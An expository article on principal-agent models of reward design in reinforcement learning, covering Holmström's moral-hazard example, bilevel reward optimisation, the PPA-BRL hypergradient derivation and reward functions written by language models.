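# Principal-agent models of reward learning in reinforcement learning

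## Principals, agents, rewards and policies

Principal-agent models describe what happens when one party, the principal, relies on another, the agent, to act on her behalf. Economists developed them around 1970 to study employment, insurance and the management of companies, where the principal cannot dictate the agent's actions and has to influence them through pay. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total numerical reward. The designer of such a system is roughly in the employer's position, because she writes the reward and leaves the actions to the system. Since about 2018, researchers have used the economic model to study how a designer should set or learn that reward, and what goes wrong when it captures only part of what she wants.

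### An employer and a worker

Ross, in *The Economic Theory of Agency* (1973), gave the problem a general form. An agent chooses an act, which together with chance determines a payoff, and the agent receives a fee that depends on that payoff. A self-interested agent chooses the act that maximizes its expected utility under the fee schedule, so the principal has to choose a schedule by considering which act the agent would choose in response. This is difficult because the principal cannot monitor the act and sees only its result. Ross remarked that if the fee could depend on the act itself, the principal could simply pay for the act she wants, and the theory would lose much of its interest.

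Six years later Holmström (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, worked out the loss this causes, and his example of a machine repairman can be followed by hand. The machine earns its owner one unit of money for every unit of time it runs before breaking down. The repairman works on it with effort a, and the running time x is then random (exponentially distributed) with mean a, so more effort makes a long run more likely but doesn't guarantee one. Effort reduces his utility by a², and a payment of w increases it by 2√w. The square root makes him risk-averse, meaning that he prefers a sure payment to a gamble with the same average. The owner cares only about the average amount she keeps. In the numerical version of the example, welfare is the owner's expected income plus half the repairman's expected utility.

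If the owner can watch the work, she pays a flat 1/4 for an effort of 1 and nothing for less. She keeps 3/4 on average, the repairman breaks even (2√(1/4) − 1² = 0), and welfare is 3/4. Economists call this the first-best outcome.

Now suppose the owner cannot watch the repairman. Under the same flat wage his utility is 1 − a², which is highest when he does nothing. Pay has to rise with the running time x for him to make any effort, and the best such contract is s(x) = (1/4 + x/2)². Twice the square root of this is 1/2 + x, so an effort of a gives him an expected utility of 1/2 + a − a², which is highest at a = 1/2. He works half as hard as in the first-best case, and welfare drops to 9/16. This is the second-best outcome, the most that any contract can achieve when pay can depend only on x. The loss arises because the repairman dislikes risk, and to motivate him the owner has to let his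 pay vary with luck, from 1/16 if the machine fails at once to 9/16 if it runs for one unit of time.

The problem is usually called moral hazard, a term from insurance, where a householder with fire cover has less reason to be careful. Arrow (1984), in *The Economics of Agency*, preferred the plainer "hidden action" because the insurance term fits only special cases.

Hidden action does not always do harm. Holmström (2016), in his Nobel lecture *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, listed the exceptions. If chance plays no part, the output reveals the effort. If the agent does not mind risk, the owner can rent him the machine for a fixed sum and let him keep everything it earns, which gives him full reason to work as hard as is worthwhile. If some results could only have come from shirking, a harsh enough penalty for those results will prevent it. Ross had described another case, in which the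 fee schedule makes the principal's utility equal to a positive multiple of the agent's plus a constant. Both then rank all risky payoffs the same way, so the agent picks the principal's preferred act even without monitoring. In other cases, the owner can reduce the harm by measuring more. Holmström's 1979 paper showed that an additional signal, however noisy, improves the contract if it carries information about the agent's action that the output lacks.

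A principal can have trouble even when she sees every action. In Arrow's second category, "hidden information", the agent knows something relevant that the principal does not, so she cannot tell whether the agent's action was the right one. His examples include a central planner who must set targets for factories without knowing how much each could produce, while the factories have reason to understate it. Holmström met this problem in his first job, at the Finnish company Ahlstrom, where he collected data for a planning model that would advise top management on how to spend scarce investment funds. People at the factories wanted to know which numbers to give him to get their own plans funded.

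### States, actions and returns

The standard model in reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of moving from one state to another under each action, and a reward for each action in each state. "Markov" means these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

Suppose software now controls the machine. The machine is either sound or worn, and in each period the software either runs it or services it. Running a sound machine earns a reward of 4 and leaves it worn half the time. Running a worn machine earns 1 and leaves it worn. Servicing earns 0 and always leaves the machine sound. A record of what happens, such as (sound, run; worn, service; sound, run), is a trajectory. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards counting for less. Here each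 period counts half as much as the one before, so the return is 4 + 0 + 4/4 = 5. The factor of one half is the discount factor, which most papers write as γ.

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. One policy for this machine is to run it always. Starting from a worn machine, the expected return is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2. Starting from a sound machine, the expected return V satisfies V = 4 + ½(½V + ½·2), which gives V = 6. Another policy is to run the machine when it is sound and service it when it is worn. A similar calculation gives expected returns of 6.4 from a sound machine and 3.2 from a worn one, so this policy is better from either state, and no other policy beats it. A reinforcement learning algorithm has to find the best policy from sampled experience, usually without knowing the transition probabilities.

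Now suppose the designer adds a penalty c for servicing, so that the reward for servicing becomes −c, and leaves the machine itself unchanged. The expected return from servicing a worn machine falls to 3.2 − 1.2c, while never servicing still brings 2, and the two are equal at c = 1. Suppose also that the designer wants the machine to be sound as much of the time as possible. With a penalty of 0.9, the software's best policy keeps the machine sound in two periods out of three over the long run, but with a penalty of 1.1, its best policy is to let the machine wear out and leave it that way. At exactly 1, both policies give the software the same return, but the designer is better off if it services the machine. *Learning to Lead* (2025) points out that in principal-agent problems in general, how the agent breaks a tie does not affect its own payoff but can affect the principal's.

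Textbook reinforcement learning takes the reward as given. Work that borrows from agency theory makes the reward depend on someone's decision, like the charge c. *Bilevel reinforcement learning via the development of hyper-gradient without lower-level convexity* (2024) takes the simplest approach. It replaces the reward r in the MDP with r(x), where x is a list of numbers the designer controls, and leaves the states, actions and transition probabilities unchanged. *Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF* (2024) also allows that decision to change how the environment behaves.

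### The correspondence

Galanti, Bookseller and Ray (2025), in *Scalable Principal-Agent Contract Design via Gradient-Based Optimization*, give four defining features of a principal-agent problem. The principal cannot dictate the agent's action. She offers a contract. The agent sees the contract and then chooses the action that is best for itself. The principal's utility depends on both the contract and the action. Reward design has all four features if one treats the reward function as the contract. The symbols below follow *PARL* (2023), a framework for training policies to suit a designer's purposes.

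| Employment | Reinforcement learning | Symbol |
|---|---|---|
| Employer (principal) | Designer | |
| Worker (agent) | Learning system | |
| Contract | Reward function | parameters ν |
| Effort | Policy | parameters θ |
| Output | Trajectory | τ |
| Pay | Return | |
| Employer's profit | Principal's objective | G |
| Worker's cost of effort | None in the basic case | |

A trajectory corresponds closely to output. In *PARL* the designer judges a trained policy by collecting and scoring its trajectories, much as an employer looks at what a worker has produced. A policy corresponds less well to effort, because a reward function normally takes the action as an input, so the designer can reward actions directly, a case Ross set aside as uninteresting. The designer's problem is more that she cannot list the right action for every state the system might meet, a difficulty economists study as incomplete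 contracts.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, point to the main difference between the two columns. A worker has his own preferences, so the employer has to give him a reason to put her interests first. A trained agent gets its objective from its designer, so in principle the two share a goal, though the reward she specifies may not match her actual goal.

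### Who moves first

In both settings the principal moves first, like the leader in a Stackelberg game. The leader commits to a choice, and the follower sees it and makes a best response, meaning whatever is optimal for the follower given that choice. Moving first lets the leader plan for this response, which can give her a reason to ask for something other than what she wants.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, show this with a language model. The leader supplies a reward model, which scores the language model's answers. The follower is the language model, which maximises that score minus a penalty for drifting from its original behaviour. In their example, the original model answers a political prompt with a left-leaning answer with probability 0.9 and a neutral one with probability 0.1. The user values the left-leaning answer at 1 and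 the neutral one at 2. The follower's best response is to multiply each original probability by e raised to the reward, then rescale. If the leader uses the user's values as the rewards, the probability of the neutral answer rises only to about 0.23, and the user's expected utility is 1.23. If the leader sets the rewards at 0 and 3 instead, that probability rises to about 0.69, and the user's expected utility, by the same true values, is 1.69.

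The penalty for drifting from the model's original behaviour corresponds to the repairman's cost of effort. The leader's reward has to outweigh this penalty, and a reward that truthfully states the user's preferences is too weak to do so. She has to exaggerate them, but only within limits, because a model that drifts too far may earn high scores with worse or incoherent text, so Wang and colleagues cap the reward.

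Most work on reward design makes the designer the leader, because she is the one with a goal. Wang and colleagues cite several papers in which the policy leads and the reward model follows. This arrangement suits training in which the two take turns adjusting to each other.

### Who learns what

"Learning" can mean three different things in these models, depending on who lacks which piece of knowledge.

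The principal may be learning the reward. She can recognise the behaviour she wants but does not know which reward parameters will produce it. In *Principal-Driven Reward Design and Agent Policy Alignment via Bilevel-RL*, Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) object that researchers often assume a reward at the outset, and that such a reward can neglect safety or wider effects on social welfare and market stability. In their method, an upper level of learning searches for reward parameters that suit the broader goals, while a lower level learns the agent's policy. The owner of the software-run machine would be learning the reward if she tried different values of the charge c and watched how often the machine was sound.

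The agent may instead be learning the principal's goals. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield mention two techniques for this. Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from behaviour to a reward function that would explain it. In the other, a robot predicts the reward from human feedback on some of its actions. If the owner had overruled the software each time it ran a worn machine, software that learns this way would estimate that she cared about the machine's condition as well as its output. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training language models, borrows from both ideas. It fits a reward model to human judgements, usually comparisons between two answers, and then trains the policy on that model. The inference about what people want happens in the reward model, which the standard procedure keeps fixed while training the policy.

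Finally, the principal may be learning the agent's costs. A designer who writes her system's entire objective has little to learn about them, but an employer has more to learn, as does anyone who wants to influence an agent that somebody else built. The classic economic models mostly assume that the principal already has the information she needs. Holmström's principal knows the agent's utility function and can forecast his effort although she never sees it. Ross observed that if the principal does not know how the agent will respond to a fee, the response is a random function from her point of view, but he solved the problem for the case in which she does know. *Learning to Lead* gives the agent a private "type" that affects its rewards. If the principal knows the agent's reward function and the distribution of types, she can work out the agent's best response to any scheme she might announce.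 Otherwise, she has to learn this from an agent with a stake in what she concludes. The agent can misreport its type to influence the principal's own action, as the factories at Ahlstrom hoped to influence the planning model.

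## Reward design as a two-level problem

The owner of the software-run machine could change only the penalty c, and she judged the result by how often the machine was sound. *Aligning Agent Policy with Principal Interests* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023), the full text of their workshop paper on principal-driven reward design, formulates this kind of situation as a general optimisation problem. The principal solves the first line below and the agent solves the second.

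Choose ν to maximise G(ν, θ*(ν)),

where θ*(ν) is the θ that maximises E[r_ν(s₀, a₀) + γ·r_ν(s₁, a₁) + γ²·r_ν(s₂, a₂) + …].

The second line is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. The agent is in state s₀, takes action a₀, moves to state s₁, and so on for a fixed number of steps. Its reward function r_ν depends on the reward parameters ν, and γ discounts later rewards. E is the expectation over randomness in the environment and in the policy's choice of actions. The policy has parameters θ, and θ*(ν) is the best response to ν. In the first line, the principal chooses ν to maximize her own objective G. The problem is bilevel because she cannot set θ directly, so for every value of ν she considers, the agent must solve a complete learning problem.

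Chakraborty and colleagues split G into two parts:

G(ν, θ*(ν)) = E[U(τ)] + Z(ν).

U(τ) is the principal's score for a trajectory τ, and the average runs over the trajectories that the trained policy produces. Z(ν) depends only on the reward parameters, so the principal can use it to favour some reward functions over others, whatever behaviour they lead to. In *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design* (2022), for example, a designer changes an existing reward so that the agent adopts a policy from a permitted set, and her penalty is the distance between the new reward and the old one.

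The machine example can be solved by hand. Let ν be the penalty c, with a negative c meaning a bonus for servicing, let U be the long-run share of time the machine is sound, and let Z be zero. As before, G is 0 for a penalty above 1 and 2/3 for a smaller one. It stays at 2/3 for a bonus below 4. If the bonus is larger than 4, servicing yields more reward than running even a sound machine, so the software services it in every period and the machine never does any work. G is then 1, so the owner's best choice as measured by G is a bonus above 4.

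Now let Z(c) = −|c|/10, which penalizes changes to the reward. A bonus of just over 4 incurs a penalty of about 0.4 and gains the owner only 1/3, so she does best to leave the reward alone. The penalty protects her because the original reward already encouraged output, which her score U leaves out.

Policies tie at c = −4 as well as at c = 1, and in both cases G depends on which policy the software picks. Chakraborty and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming the best response is always unique.

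### A workbench and a tax system

The paper's first example is a robot arm that carries components from a fixed position to a workbench. The principal chooses where to put the workbench, so ν is its position (x, y), and she wants the arm to use as little energy as possible. The arm's reward is

r_ν = −λ₁‖s − ν‖² − λ₂‖w‖²,

where s is the arm's state (its angle and angular velocity), w is the angular velocity alone, and λ₁ and λ₂ are weights. The first term penalises distance from the workbench, and the second penalises speed. Energy does not appear in the arm's reward. The principal could add it, and the arm would then move more economically to wherever the workbench stands, but no reward would let the arm move the workbench.

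The principal maximises the sum of −a·w over the steps of a trajectory, where a is the arm's angular acceleration. As written, this score can favour a violent movement over a gentle one. In the paper's model, each step adds w to the angle and a to w. To turn through an angle of 2 and stop, the arm can accelerate by 2 and then brake by 2, or it can accelerate by 1, coast for a step and brake by 1. The violent movement scores 4 and the gentle one scores 1, because a and w have opposite signs when the arm brakes, so the formula counts braking as energy recovered. Replacing a·w with its absolute value would put the two movements in the right order.

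In the second example, the principal is a government and ν is a set of tax rates, with a rate x on income and a rate yᵢ on each good i. In each period, a household decides how many hours to work and how much of each good to consume. Its assets grow by its after-tax wages and shrink by its spending. The household's reward rises with its assets and consumption, and falls with the square of the hours it works. The government's social welfare score also rises with assets and consumption, but it adds the logarithm of a tax revenue term, which the household's reward lacks, and has no penalty for hours worked.

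A one-period version shows why the government has to plan for the household's response. Suppose the household earns 1 per hour, pays tax at rate x, and chooses its hours to maximise its after-tax income minus the square of its hours. It then works (1 − x)/2 hours, and the government collects x(1 − x)/2. Revenue is highest, at 1/8, when the tax rate is one half. If the government expected the household to keep working the half hour it would work without a tax, it would set the rate at 100% and collect nothing, because the household would not work.

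The tax example fits the formulation imperfectly in two ways. First, taxes change how quickly assets build up, but ν in the formulation affects only the reward, not the transition probabilities. The wider framework in *Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF* fits better because it lets the principal's decision change the environment too. Second, households have preferences that the government can influence but did not design.

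The paper's experiments use a grid world, not either of the examples. An agent starts at one corner and earns reward for reaching a goal quickly. The principal chooses the goal's position and wants it near a target of her own. Her objective is the agent's reward plus λ times a penalty for the distance between goal and target. With λ at 1, the method moved the goal towards the agent's starting point, and with λ at 30 it kept the goal near the target. This is the expected result if the method works, but the experiment compares values of λ, not methods. The experiments in *PARL*, a later version of the same work, use robot tasks with simulated human preferences, so they don't test the workbench or tax example either.

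### Why the principal does not hand over her own objective

The principal could use U itself as the reward, without a second level, if U were a sum of rewards for individual steps, Z were zero, and the agent always found the best policy for whatever reward it got. The two-level problem is worth solving only where one of these conditions fails, or where part of what she wants is outside the agent's control, like the position of the workbench.

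U can be too expensive to use as the reward. A learning algorithm may need a reward at each of millions of steps, and if a person has to watch the robot to score it, the principal can score only a sample of trajectories. Chakraborty and colleagues note that collecting large amounts of human feedback can be expensive or infeasible.

A score can also be easy to compute but give the agent too little to learn from. The simplest way to describe a task is to give a reward of 1 for finishing it and 0 otherwise. If finishing takes ten correct moves in a row, with four options each time, an agent choosing at random succeeds about once in a million attempts, and until it succeeds it can't learn which moves are better. Designers therefore add intermediate rewards, for example for getting closer to the goal, but these can teach the agent the wrong behavior.

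### Limited agents

The remaining reason has the longest history in reinforcement learning. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) asked which reward function evolution would give an animal. They defined the optimal reward function as the one, from a given set, that leads to the highest average fitness across a range of environments when a given agent learns from it. A fitness function scores the agent's whole history in each environment.

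Fitness here corresponds to U, but it is measured over the agent's whole history, including its mistakes while learning. In the formulation of Chakraborty and colleagues, the principal scores only the final policy θ*(ν). The difference matters because a reward that would be useless to a perfect learner can help one that learns by trial and error.

In one experiment by Singh and colleagues, a simulated animal lives for 75,000 steps on a 6 × 6 grid, with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rises by 1 for each step on which it is not hungry. Drinking adds nothing to fitness, but a thirsty animal cannot eat. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, and the best gave the animal −0.05 when hungry and thirsty and −0.01 when only hungry. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one included a penalty for thirst. The size of the penalty mattered a good deal, because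 some reward functions made avoiding thirst so attractive that the animal didn't eat often enough.

In another experiment, boxes contained food only in the second half of the animal's life. The best reward function rewarded opening a box for its own sake. The animal learned to open boxes while they were still empty, so it could eat as soon as food appeared.

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, moved the idea from evolution to engineering. They argued that a designer should often give a limited agent goals that differ from her own, and that the right difference depends on the limitation. In their first experiment, a bird looks for worms in three corridors, and the designer wants it to eat as many as possible. The bird plans a fixed number of steps ahead. If the worm is further away than that, the designer's own reward gives the bird no reason to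 go anywhere in particular. Sorg and colleagues added a reward for actions that the bird had not taken recently in its current position, which makes it search systematically. At some planning depths, this improved the bird's performance at least as much as planning two steps further ahead. At a depth of 8, enough to find the worm from anywhere, the designer's own reward was already optimal.

The effect was larger for a bird that could see a worm only when standing on it. With the designer's reward, it ate about one worm every 116,000 steps, while a bird moving at random ate one every 167. With the best reward that Sorg and colleagues found, which gave the search bonus almost seven times the weight of eating, it ate one every 13 steps. A more capable bird, which kept track of where the worm might be, ate one every 9.

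Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without limits would gain nothing from a reward other than the designer's own. If so, the case for a different reward weakens as agents improve at planning and learning. Their evidence comes mostly from small worlds they built to expose particular weaknesses, although they also found gains on acrobot, a standard task in which a two-jointed arm must swing its tip above a line.

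These searches take a lot of computation, because the designer has to simulate the agent's learning for each reward function she tries. In a second paper from 2010, *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, the same three researchers instead improved the reward gradually during the agent's lifetime. *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search*, from the same year, evolved reward functions as small computer programs.

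### Blending a designer's hints with the task's own reward

A designer often has a reward that defines success but is too sparse to learn from, and a rough idea of how to succeed. Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023), in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, use a two-level problem to combine them. They credit Singh and colleagues with the idea and describe the work of Chakraborty and colleagues as concurrent. In their experiments the agent's reward is

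ν₁(s, a) + ν₂(s) × (task reward) + ν₃(s) × (hint reward).

The upper level adjusts the three functions ν₁, ν₂ and ν₃ and evaluates the resulting policy by the task reward alone. It keeps the hints if they help, and can set ν₃ to zero or make it negative if they mislead the agent. The method also learns the agent's discount factor and subtracts a multiple of it from the principal's objective, in the role of Z. This favours rewards that work even for a short-sighted agent, meaning rewards that soon reflect whether an action was good.

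Gupta and colleagues compared the method with adding the hint reward to the task reward, and with potential-based shaping. Potential-based shaping adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward, where Φ is a function of the state, and leaves the best policy unchanged. The table gives average scores on two standard tasks. In CartPole, the agent balances a pole on a cart for up to 500 steps. In Mountain Car, it rocks a weak car back and forth to get up a hill, and a score near 1 is close to the best possible.

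| Method | CartPole, good hints | CartPole, bad hints | Mountain Car, good hints | Mountain Car, partly good hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-level blending | 487 | 476 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Simple addition | 499 | 9 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| Potential-based shaping | 9 | 500 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Simple addition is slightly better than blending when the hints are good, but it collapses when they are bad. Blending avoids that collapse, so it is the safer choice for a designer who doesn't know how good her hints are.

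The comparison with shaping is less informative because some of the hints rewarded actions, while the guarantee for shaping covers only functions of the state. Gupta and colleagues extended the formula to actions, but because γ is below 1, an agent that followed good advice at every step then lost a little reward each time. The same effect explains how shaping could reach 500 with bad hints.

In a grid world with a reward of 100 at the goal, they placed a misleading bonus of 50 in the centre. An agent that maximises the sum of the two rewards can circle around the centre and ignore the goal. The blending method learned to turn the bonus into a penalty. They also proved that a suitable blend can correct certain errors in the learning algorithm, such as the bias caused by inconsistent discounting. This extends Sorg and colleagues' argument about agents that plan badly to flawed learning algorithms.

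### Reward functions written by language models

In most of these methods, a person decides the form of the reward function and the search fills in the numbers. Language models, like the genetic programming of 2010, can write the whole function as code. *Weights or Skills?* (2026), a survey of robot learning, describes Eureka as the standard example. Eureka gives a language model the source code of a simulated environment and a description of the task. The language model writes a reward function, and a reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy on it. The language model then reads a summary of the training statistics and writes improved versions. According to the survey, Eureka's rewards beat those written by human experts on 83% of 29 tasks.

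This is still a two-level problem, with code in place of ν and a language model in place of a formula for changing it. The search needs no derivatives, which would be an advantage even with the machine, where a small change in c almost always leaves G unchanged and so doesn't show which way to change c. The main solution methods for the two-level problem do use derivatives and need a policy that responds smoothly to the reward.

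Work from 2025 and 2026 has mostly refined the search. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) keeps the best reward function so far, gives the language model that function's code and performance figures, and asks for variations. *EvoNav* (2026) applies a similar loop to robot navigation. It starts from a simple reward with a bonus for arriving, a penalty for collisions and a term for distance to the goal. The language model then receives each candidate's performance measures, not just a ranking, so it can address a particular weakness. *R^2E* (2026) produces 16 candidates in each of five rounds and explores most widely in the early rounds.

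Computation still limits reward search, as it did in 2009 and 2010. *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026) points out that methods like Eureka need many full training runs, with thousands of policy updates after each call to the language model. Its alternative drops the reward and has the language model rewrite the robot's control code after every attempt, which is faster but gives lower peak performance on tasks that benefit from long training. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) keeps the reward but splits the task into short subtasks, arguing that a reward for the whole task tends to be complicated and to require human feedback or a long search. *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same kind of evolutionary search to find new learning rules instead of rewards.

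In *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025), the designer updates the reward as the agent's policy changes. In one worked case, the agent starts by choosing among all its actions at random. The first reward penalises one bad action, and the agent drops it. The next reward penalises a second bad action as well, and so on. The principal in Chakraborty and colleagues' model, by contrast, considers only the policy at the end of training.

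### The score the principal must already have

The two-level formulation takes U as given. The principal may not know which reward will produce good behaviour, but she must be able to score the behaviour she sees. Gupta and colleagues assume that the task reward is right, and automated reward writing relies on performance measures that people chose. An error in U carries over to the learned behaviour. The owner who scored only soundness got a machine that never ran, and a better search over workbench positions would not correct a formula that favours violent movements.

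*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) observes that a designer's preferences are complex and hard to specify exactly, so the agent optimises a proxy for them. Adding an upper level does not remove this difficulty if U is also a proxy, but it gives the principal more freedom in what she measures, since U can depend on a whole trajectory and on things the agent never sees. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) allows for this by giving the designer her own stream of observations, which can contain more than the agent's. If she can recognise good behaviour but cannot write down a score for it, she can fit one to human comparisons, and the score then also depends on ν.

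## How the principal adjusts the reward through the agent's response

A principal who can score behaviour still has to find reward parameters ν that lead to good scores. She can try values one at a time if ν is a single penalty, but not if it is thousands of weights in a neural network. She could instead use the derivative of G with respect to ν to adjust all the weights at once. Because ν affects the agent's behaviour only through training, this derivative, called the hypergradient, has to include the change in the trained policy. *Aligning Agent Policy with Externalities* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023), which later became *PARL*, derived it for the two-level problem.

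### Deriving the hypergradient

The principal's average score is the sum of U(τ)·P(τ) over all trajectories τ, where P(τ) is the probability that the trained policy produces τ. Changing ν does not alter the score of any given trajectory, only its probability. Write ∇_ν for the derivative with respect to each component of ν. The derivative of P(τ) equals P(τ) times the derivative of log P(τ), so

∇_ν E[U(τ)] = E[U(τ) · ∇_ν log P(τ)].

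P(τ) is a product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, and the transition terms drop out because they do not depend on ν. This leaves

∇_ν G = E[U(τ) · Σ_h ∇_ν log π(a_h | s_h)] + ∇_ν Z(ν),

where π(a_h | s_h) is the trained policy's probability of the action taken at step h. The principal can estimate the average by running the policy and scoring what it does, even if she doesn't know the transition probabilities. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains policies with nearly the same formula, but takes the derivative with respect to θ, which appears in the policy itself. The reward parameters ν do not appear there.

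The chain rule connects the two. A change in ν moves the trained parameters θ*(ν), and this changes the action probabilities:

∇_ν log π = ∇_ν θ*(ν) · ∇_θ log π.

The factor ∇_θ log π is easy to compute from the policy. The other factor describes how the result of training would change if the reward changed slightly, and it is preferable to compute this without retraining the agent for every component of ν.

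The implicit function theorem gives the answer without retraining. Let V(ν, θ) be the agent's expected return. At the agent's optimum its slope in θ is zero, so ∇_θ V(ν, θ*(ν)) = 0. This holds for every ν. When ν changes, it therefore tilts the agent's objective a little, and θ* has to move just enough to bring the slope back to zero:

∇²_νθ V + ∇_ν θ*(ν) · ∇²_θ V = 0, so ∇_ν θ*(ν) = −∇²_νθ V · (∇²_θ V)⁻¹.

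The mixed derivative ∇²_νθ V measures the tilt. The matrix ∇²_θ V, called the Hessian, measures how sharply the objective curves at the optimum. If it curves sharply, the optimum barely moves, and if it is nearly flat, a small tilt can move the optimum a long way. Substituting this into the earlier formula gives the full hypergradient:

∇_ν G = −E[U(τ) · Σ_h ∇²_νθ V · (∇²_θ V)⁻¹ · ∇_θ log π(a_h | s_h)] + ∇_ν Z(ν).

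The main difficulty is inverting the Hessian, which has a trillion entries for a policy with a million parameters and may not be invertible.

### An agent that is fast or careful

In a one-step example, the agent can work fast for a reward of 1 or carefully for a reward of ν. The principal scores careful work 1 and fast work 0, with a penalty of 0.1ν² for the reward parameter, so Z(ν) = −0.1ν².

The agent maximises its expected reward plus the entropy of its choice, a measure of randomness that is highest when both options are equally likely. Let p be the probability that the agent is careful, and let θ be the logarithm of the odds p/(1 − p), so that p = σ(θ) = 1/(1 + e^−θ). The derivative of this objective with respect to θ is p(1 − p)(ν − 1 − θ), which is zero at θ* = ν − 1, so the agent is careful with probability σ(ν − 1). This is a softmax rule, in which the agent chooses each option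 with probability proportional to e^(reward/temperature), with a temperature of 1 here.

At the optimum the mixed derivative is p(1 − p) and the Hessian is −p(1 − p), so the theorem gives a derivative of 1 for θ*, as it should for θ* = ν − 1. The derivative of log p with respect to θ is 1 − p. Only careful work scores anything, and it happens with probability p, so the hypergradient is

p(1 − p) − 0.2ν.

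At ν = 0 the agent is careful 27% of the time and the hypergradient is about 0.20, so the principal should raise ν. If each step is twice the hypergradient, ν rises from 0 to 0.39, then 0.69, then 0.90. It settles at about 1.23, where the agent is careful about 56% of the time and G has risen from 0.27 to 0.41. A principal who treated the agent's behaviour as fixed would include only the cost term, −0.2ν, in the gradient and would keep ν at zero.

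Suppose there is no entropy bonus and the agent takes the larger reward. It is then always fast when ν is below 1, giving G = −0.1ν², and always careful when ν is above 1, giving G = 1 − 0.1ν². The principal would do best with ν barely above 1, where G is almost 0.9. But the derivative of G is −0.2ν on both sides of ν = 1, so a principal who followed it from ν = 1.5 would lower ν past 1, where G drops by 1, and end at ν = 0. The derivation also fails, because without the entropy bonus the slope in θ is p(1 − p)(ν − 1), and no finite θ makes it zero unless ν is exactly 1.

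An agent with a temperature of 0.1, for which p = σ(10(ν − 1)), lies between these cases. The principal's best ν is about 1.36, which makes the agent careful 97% of the time and gives a G of 0.79. She will not find it if she starts from ν = 0, where the agent is careful about once in 20,000 attempts and a slightly larger ν hardly changes that. The hypergradient reaches zero at ν ≈ 0.002, and any starting point below about 0.55 leads to that value. A low temperature makes the agent more useful to a principal who already has a good reward, but harder to steer for one who doesn't.

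### PPA-BRL and its guarantee

Chakraborty and colleagues built the hypergradient into an algorithm called PPA-BRL (Principal driven Policy Alignment via Bilevel RL), which *PARL* renames A-PARL. The algorithm has an inner loop for the agent and an outer loop for the principal.

1. Keep ν fixed and train the policy for K steps. Each step samples N trajectories and moves θ towards a higher return under the current reward.
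2. Use the resulting parameters in place of the exact optimum θ*(ν), and estimate the hypergradient.
3. Move ν a small step in the direction of the hypergradient, then return to step 1. Stop after T rounds.

The inner loop stops early, so its policy is not quite the best response and the hypergradient is slightly wrong. Under the paper's assumptions, the bound on this error shrinks by a constant factor with each inner step, and the analysis lets K grow from round to round. Its main theorem then bounds the average squared size of the hypergradient:

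(1/T) · Σ_t ‖∇_ν G(ν_t, θ*(ν_t))‖² ≤ C/T,

where C is a constant that depends on the starting point and on the smoothness of the problem. To cut the bound by a factor of ten, the principal needs ten times as many rounds.

A small hypergradient means that small changes to ν would hardly improve G, but ν may still be a poor choice. With an agent temperature of 0.1, for example, the hypergradient is small at ν ≈ 0.002, where G is practically zero, and the theorem does not rule out ending up there.

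The assumptions are also demanding. The agent's objective must have a unique optimum and a Hessian whose eigenvalues stay away from zero. It must also satisfy the Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PL) condition, which requires the squared norm of the gradient to be at least a fixed positive multiple of the shortfall from the best achievable return. The gradient therefore cannot be close to zero when the return is far from optimal.

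The fast-or-careful agent without an entropy bonus violates this condition. At ν = 2, an agent that is careful 1% of the time gets 0.99 less than it could, but its slope is only 0.0099. If it is careful 0.1% of the time, the shortfall is about the same and the slope is ten times smaller, so no fixed multiple of the slope can bound the shortfall. An entropy bonus makes the optimum unique in this example, but the slopes can still be small. Chakraborty and colleagues cite results that the condition holds for common types of policy, but *Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF* points out that these results are non-uniform, meaning the multiple can change from one policy to another, as it does in this example.

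The formula that PPA-BRL uses to estimate the Hessian also contains an error. It averages the return times the second derivatives of the log-probabilities but omits a term with products of first derivatives. Adding the same constant to every reward reveals the error, because this changes the formula's value but not the agent's best policy or the true Hessian. The error does not affect the derivation of the hypergradient.

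The theorem applies to exact averages over trajectories, but Chakraborty and colleagues acknowledge that only sampled estimates are available in practice. The abstract of *PARL* describes the 1/T result as a bound on sample complexity, although T counts rounds and each round needs many trajectories. In *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity*, Saxena, Gaur and Aggarwal (2026) credit the algorithm with a bound on iterations and none on samples.

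### Removing the Hessian

In the fast-or-careful example one could have skipped the Hessian and differentiated σ(ν − 1) directly. *Bilevel reinforcement learning via the development of hyper-gradient without lower-level convexity* extends this shortcut to problems with many steps. With an entropy bonus at temperature λ, the agent's best policy is

π*(a | s) = exp((Q*(s, a) − V*(s))/λ).

Q*(s, a) is the highest return, including entropy, that the agent can expect after taking action a in state s. V*(s) is the corresponding value before it has chosen an action. Taking logarithms and differentiating gives

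∇_ν log π* = (∇_ν Q* − ∇_ν V*)/λ.

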